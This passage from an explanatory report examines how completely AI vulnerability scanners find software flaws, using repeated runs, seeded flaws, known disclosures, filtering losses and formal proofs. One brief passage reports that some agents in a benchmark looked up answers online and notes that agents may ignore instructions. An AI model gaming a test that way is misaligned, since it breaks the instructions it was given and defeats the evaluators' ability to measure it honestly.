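A language model can give different answers to the same question, so one scan is only a sample of what the tool can find. Wu and colleagues scanned the same version of Pillow ten times with identical settings.

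| Where the findings appeared | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| In any one scan | 125 to 147 |
| In at least one of the ten scans | 243 |
| In all ten scans | 56 |
| In only one scan | 55 |

The totals were similar, but on average about a fifth of one scan's findings were missing from another. Nobody had confirmed these findings, so some are probably false alarms.

Other tools also give different results from run to run. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes five runs on the firmware and chip designs that a device relies on to check its other software. The runs produced 25 distinct issues, of which 16 appeared in only one run and three in all five. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that, given the same instructions, Mythos Preview produced different numbers of issues and different severity rankings. Tenable sells conventional scanning tools, which give the same result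 every time.

False alarms may vary more than real findings. When Tal and colleagues ran each Claude configuration five times, 85% of the findings that matched their reference list appeared in every run, but only 14% of the others did. According to Snyk, a finding counted as a match if it named the right type of flaw, even in the wrong file. This rule probably makes the matched findings look more stable.

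This variation can mislead a team used to conventional scanners. Such a team usually assumes a flaw is fixed when it disappears from the next scan, as a DZone article points out, but a flaw that disappears from a language model's results may still be in the code.

More runs find more flaws, but with diminishing returns. Ten scans of Pillow produced 243 findings. On average, three scans produced 76% of these, and five produced 86%. From the overlap between scans, Wu and colleagues estimated that the tool could report about 302 findings, of which the ten scans had produced about 80%. Yet the ten scans caught only four of the 21 vulnerabilities that people later disclosed (19%), and a typical scan caught one. Repeated scans can make up for a model's inconsistent judgment, but they can't find flaws in code that the tool never gives to the model.

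A model can also be consistently wrong. Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, gave six models four WordPress plugins, each with a known flaw, and ran every test three times. Gemini 3.1 was the most consistent, getting the same outcome all three times in 95% of cases, but it found the known flaw in only 48% of attempts. In one plugin, all six models missed the flaw every time.

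### A different model, method or reviewer

A second model may find flaws that the first one always misses. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small, cheap models on 95 real vulnerabilities. Four runs of the best model found 65 of them, while one run of each of the four best models found an average of 68. When the models also received a summary of the software's purpose and structure, four runs of all ten together found 84 and missed the other 11.

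Even a large set of models can miss bugs. Galea Curmi and Wilde eventually confirmed 841 bugs in their codebase, including ordinary ones, and 65 of these had not appeared in any of the 48 runs that compared combinations of model and agent software.

A new flaw found within the stated limits disproves the supplier's claim. A second search that finds nothing is useful evidence only if it could have found flaws the first search missed. A fuzzer is a good second check for memory errors in an image library, but it is nearly useless for deciding whether a nurse should be able to open a particular patient's scan.

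A human expert can check the list by reading a random sample of the code in which the tool reported nothing. Reviewing only the reported flaws would measure false alarms but not missed flaws. Suppose the library has 1,000 functions with no reported flaws, and the expert reads 50 of them and finds none. With 95% confidence, at most about 6% of the functions, or 60, contain a flaw that the expert would have noticed. If the expert would notice only half of the flaws, the limit rises to about 120 functions. The sample can therefore reveal a very poor search, but it can't show that only one or two flaws remain.

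### Testing recall with seeded flaws

A seeded flaw is one planted on purpose, or a known one left in place. Leverett and colleagues cite earlier work on injecting vulnerabilities to learn how many of them security testers find. The same test works for an AI tool.

Suppose a team plants 20 flaws in the image library. The tool finds 17 of them, as well as the 170 real flaws on its list.

recall = 17 / 20 = 85%

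estimated number of real flaws = 170 / 0.85 = 200

By this estimate, the list is missing about 30 flaws. But 20 seeds are a small sample, and the 95% interval for recall runs from about 64% to 95%. Dividing 170 by each end gives about 179 to 266 real flaws in all, so the list could be missing about 9 to 96. The table shows how the range changes with other results.

| Seeded flaws found | 95% interval for recall | Real flaws in all, if the tool lists 170 |
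|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 64% to 95% | 179 to 266 |
| 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% | 170 to 203 |
| 85 of 100 | 77% to 91% | 187 to 222 |

Even a perfect score on 20 seeds is compatible with 33 missing flaws.

All these figures assume that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones, but planted flaws are often easier to find. People plant mistakes they know how to make, and they usually want a test that triggers each one, which favors flaws that cause a crash. A planted change may also look out of place in the surrounding code.

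Planted flaws can be easier to find than the real flaws left in well-tested software, which have survived years of searching. In the AI Cyber Challenge, an ordinary fuzzer could find more than half of the planted flaws. If developers had already fuzzed the image library for years, few of its remaining flaws would be that easy to find. The tool would then find a larger share of the planted flaws than of the real ones, and the list would be missing more real flaws than calculated.

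Test results can be an unreliable guide for AI tools in particular. Ting Zhang and colleagues report that a model's performance on data resembling its training examples poorly predicts its performance on real code.

### Using flaws that are already known

A team can avoid artificial flaws by testing the tool on an old version of the library that contains real flaws people found later. But as in the patching studies, the model may remember a published flaw from its training data rather than find it.

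Agents can also look up the answer online, as some did in early tests by Neef and colleagues, who then told all the models not to browse. Cutting off internet access would be safer, since an agent may ignore an instruction.

Another remedy is to use flaws that became public after the model's training ended. *Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) included seven of these among its 35 test cases. Galea Curmi and Wilde used a codebase whose flaws were still secret, although the code itself may have been in the models' training data.

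Known flaws are also a biased sample, because somebody managed to find them. The security company AISLE built HoF-Bench from 95 flaws that its own AI system had found. Recall is probably higher on flaws that one AI system has found than on flaws that every AI system has missed so far.

### How much AI scanners find

The table compares five 2026 studies that measured recall on known flaws.

| Study | Known flaws | Share found |
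|---|---|---|
| *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* | Three familiar kinds of memory-handling error in C and C++ | About 60%, on average, for two general coding agents |
| Simecek and colleagues | 95 flaws in eight projects | 40% to 68%, after four runs per model |
| Neef and colleagues | One flaw in each of four WordPress plugins | 35% to 63% |
| Wu and colleagues | 64 flaws disclosed after the wolfSSL version tested | 5% to 52% |
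| Armillotta and colleagues | 35 flaws involving permissions or exposed information | 14% to 20% for two Claude agents without special help, 57% for a purpose-built system |

None of these tools came close to finding every flaw, and some of the tests were easier than a real search. Simecek and colleagues told the models which files to examine, usually fewer than a thousand lines in total. In two of their five sets of instructions, Neef and colleagues named the kind of flaw to look for.

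In *Revelio* (2026), the researchers took a similar shortcut by directing each agent to the one file that contained the known flaw. They argue that this gives the same answer as a full scan at a much lower cost. Their argument is reasonable for a tool that examines every file with equal effort, but an agent that chooses where to look might never have opened that file.

Stronger models may do better than these figures. Simecek and colleagues avoided the most expensive models, and none of the rows covers the newest ones. Still, a supplier who claims nearly complete recall should be able to show a test in which the tool achieved it.

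Recall also depends on the code. With the added summary, the models in HoF-Bench found 71% to 100% of the flaws in JavaScript but only 16% to 62% of those in C. A supplier shouldn't use a score from a JavaScript web application to vouch for an image library written in C.

### Flaws that don't cause a crash

A harness that accepts a finding only when the program crashes or a memory-error detector halts it will reject many real flaws. Armillotta and colleagues describe one in libvirt, a program that manages virtual machines. One of its functions sets how long libvirt waits for a reply from a virtual machine. The function didn't check whether a user had read-only access, so users who should not have been able to change this setting could set the wait to zero and disrupt the service.

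Each line of the function was correct, and no memory error occurred. To recognize the flaw, a reviewer had to know that similar functions in libvirt refused read-only users. General agents did poorly on such flaws, where the rule is spread across a large codebase. Armillotta and colleagues built a system that first gathers evidence about a project's rules and then compares similar functions. It found 20 of the 35 flaws in at least one of three runs. It also produced about 87 other findings for each known flaw it found, so benefiting from its higher recall would take a lot of human effort.

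Tools can also miss flaws in cryptographic code. None of the tools that Wu and colleagues tested on wolfSSL detected that the library could encrypt several messages with a number that it should use only once. The mistake appeared only across a series of messages, so no single line of code was dangerous by itself. AI could find this flaw, because Mythos Preview had already done so.

Business rules can fail without any technical fault. An online shop's program might refund the same order twice and run normally both times. Configuration errors may not be in the source code. A hospital could install a flawless image library but store its scans in a folder that anyone on the internet can open.

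If somebody specifies the rule, a harness can test for violations. For libvirt, it would log in as a read-only user and try to change the waiting time.

A blind spot can also make the estimate from 20 seeds wrong. Suppose the seeds were all memory errors, but the tool's list contains 150 memory errors and 20 permission flaws. If the tool finds 85% of memory errors and only 20% of permission flaws, the library has about 176 memory errors and 100 permission flaws. The total of 276 is above the estimated range of 179 to 266, because that range accounts only for chance variation in how many seeds the tool finds, not for the lack of permission flaws among the seeds.

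### Real flaws lost in filtering

A tool can find a real flaw and then discard it as a false alarm. Galea Curmi and Wilde had each model review its own findings, then checked the ones it had rejected. Of 1,232 rejected reports, 680 (55%) were correct, though many of these duplicated findings that the model had kept. Not counting duplicates, the models kept 3,979 correct findings across all the combinations and discarded 455, or about a tenth of the total.

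In HoF-Bench, a model reviewed each finding up to three times, and another model call made the final decision. This process rejected 645 findings that would have passed with only one or two reviews, and 70 of them correctly described a known flaw. The full process still kept slightly more correct results than a single review would have, because later reviews restored findings that the first had rejected.

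TitanCA's filter may discard up to 23 of every 100 vulnerable functions, which rules out a claim of completeness.

Filtering also explains most of the variation between the ten scans of Pillow. In 98% of the cases where a finding was missing from a scan, the model had examined the same code and judged it harmless.

A harness may also fail to test a finding. Wu and colleagues' tool produced 2,933 findings in 14 other projects. Running the software supported 644 of them, and the tool rejected 1,099. Another 382 had a plausible explanation but no supporting test result, and the researchers had not yet tried to test the remaining 808. A list of only the 644 supported findings would leave out these 1,190 unresolved ones. The supplier should report them separately, because failing to test a finding is not evidence that it is false.

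Losses compound from stage to stage. If a search finds 80 of 100 flaws, the filter keeps 90% of those, and the harness reproduces 75% of the ones kept, the final list contains 54. A team that tests recall with seeded flaws should therefore run them through the whole process and count how many reach the final list.

A clean scan after repairs can also be misleading if the same detector was used to find the original flaws. *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines* (Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues, 2024) models a system that detects flaws, fixes them and checks the result with the same detector. If the detector finds 80 of 100 flaws and the system fixes all 80 correctly, the second check in this model finds nothing, although 20 flaws remain. A language model might find a few of the 20 on another run, but it would probably miss most of them.

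The hospital can ask for a random sample of the rejected findings. If an expert checks 100 of them and 10 are real flaws, the supplier has good reason to review the rest.

### Flaws that outsiders report later

A flaw that an outsider reports after the search is a definite miss if it existed in the version the tool searched and is of a kind and severity the list was supposed to cover. To check the first condition, someone has to find out when the flaw entered the code.

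Without these details, readers can't calculate a miss rate from a count of outside reports. Mozilla, for example, hasn't said how many of the externally reported bugs it fixed in April were in files its agents had already searched.

The harder outsiders have looked for flaws, the more strongly a lack of reports suggests that the list is complete. A year without reports is encouraging for Firefox, which many skilled people study, but it means much less for a library that nobody has examined. Attackers who find a flaw also have a reason not to report it.

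A team can try this test without waiting a year by running the tool on last year's version and comparing the results with the flaws that people have reported since, as Wu and colleagues did with wolfSSL. Together, the tools they tested found 43 of the 64 later flaws and missed 21. The team still has to make sure that the model had no access to reports of those flaws, in its training data or elsewhere.

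### What a defender can claim

The table lists statements that a defender could justify, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Statement | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "Version 4.2 had at least these 170 flaws." | Reviewers have confirmed each one |
| "The tool examined all the C code for memory errors." | A record of the search, including what each step left out |
| "Five more runs found nothing new." | Runs on the same code with the same settings |
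| "A different method found nothing new either." | A search with comparable effort that can find what the first one tends to miss |
| "We have probably missed between 9 and 96 flaws of these kinds." | The whole process found 17 of 20 realistic test flaws that the model didn't already know |
| "Skilled outsiders have searched this version for two years and found only one flaw that we missed." | A record of their work and the date each reported flaw entered the code |
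| "No image file can make this component write outside its memory." | A formal proof whose assumptions hold |

Developers cannot conclude from a search that no flaws remain, because even a very thorough search leaves some inputs untried and some kinds of mistake unconsidered. To rule out every violation of a rule, they need a proof. They write the rule as a mathematical specification, then prove, usually with software that checks each step, that the program follows it for every possible input.

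The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, completed such a proof in 2009 for just under 9,000 lines of C. They assumed that the compiler and the processor worked correctly, so the proof can't rule out a processor flaw like Spectre.

A specification can also leave out something important. In the cloakroom, a manager could prove that the attendant never hands over a coat without the matching ticket, but a thief with a stolen ticket would still get the coat. Similarly, proof that the image library never writes outside its memory wouldn't show that the scanner displays the right patient's image.

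To justify the claim that "no flaws remain", the supplier would have to prove that the product meets a specification covering every security guarantee the hospital relies on, and the proof's assumptions would have to hold on the hospital's machines. Few suppliers have such a specification for a whole product, but they can often prove a narrower property of a small, critical component and use the other kinds of evidence for the rest.
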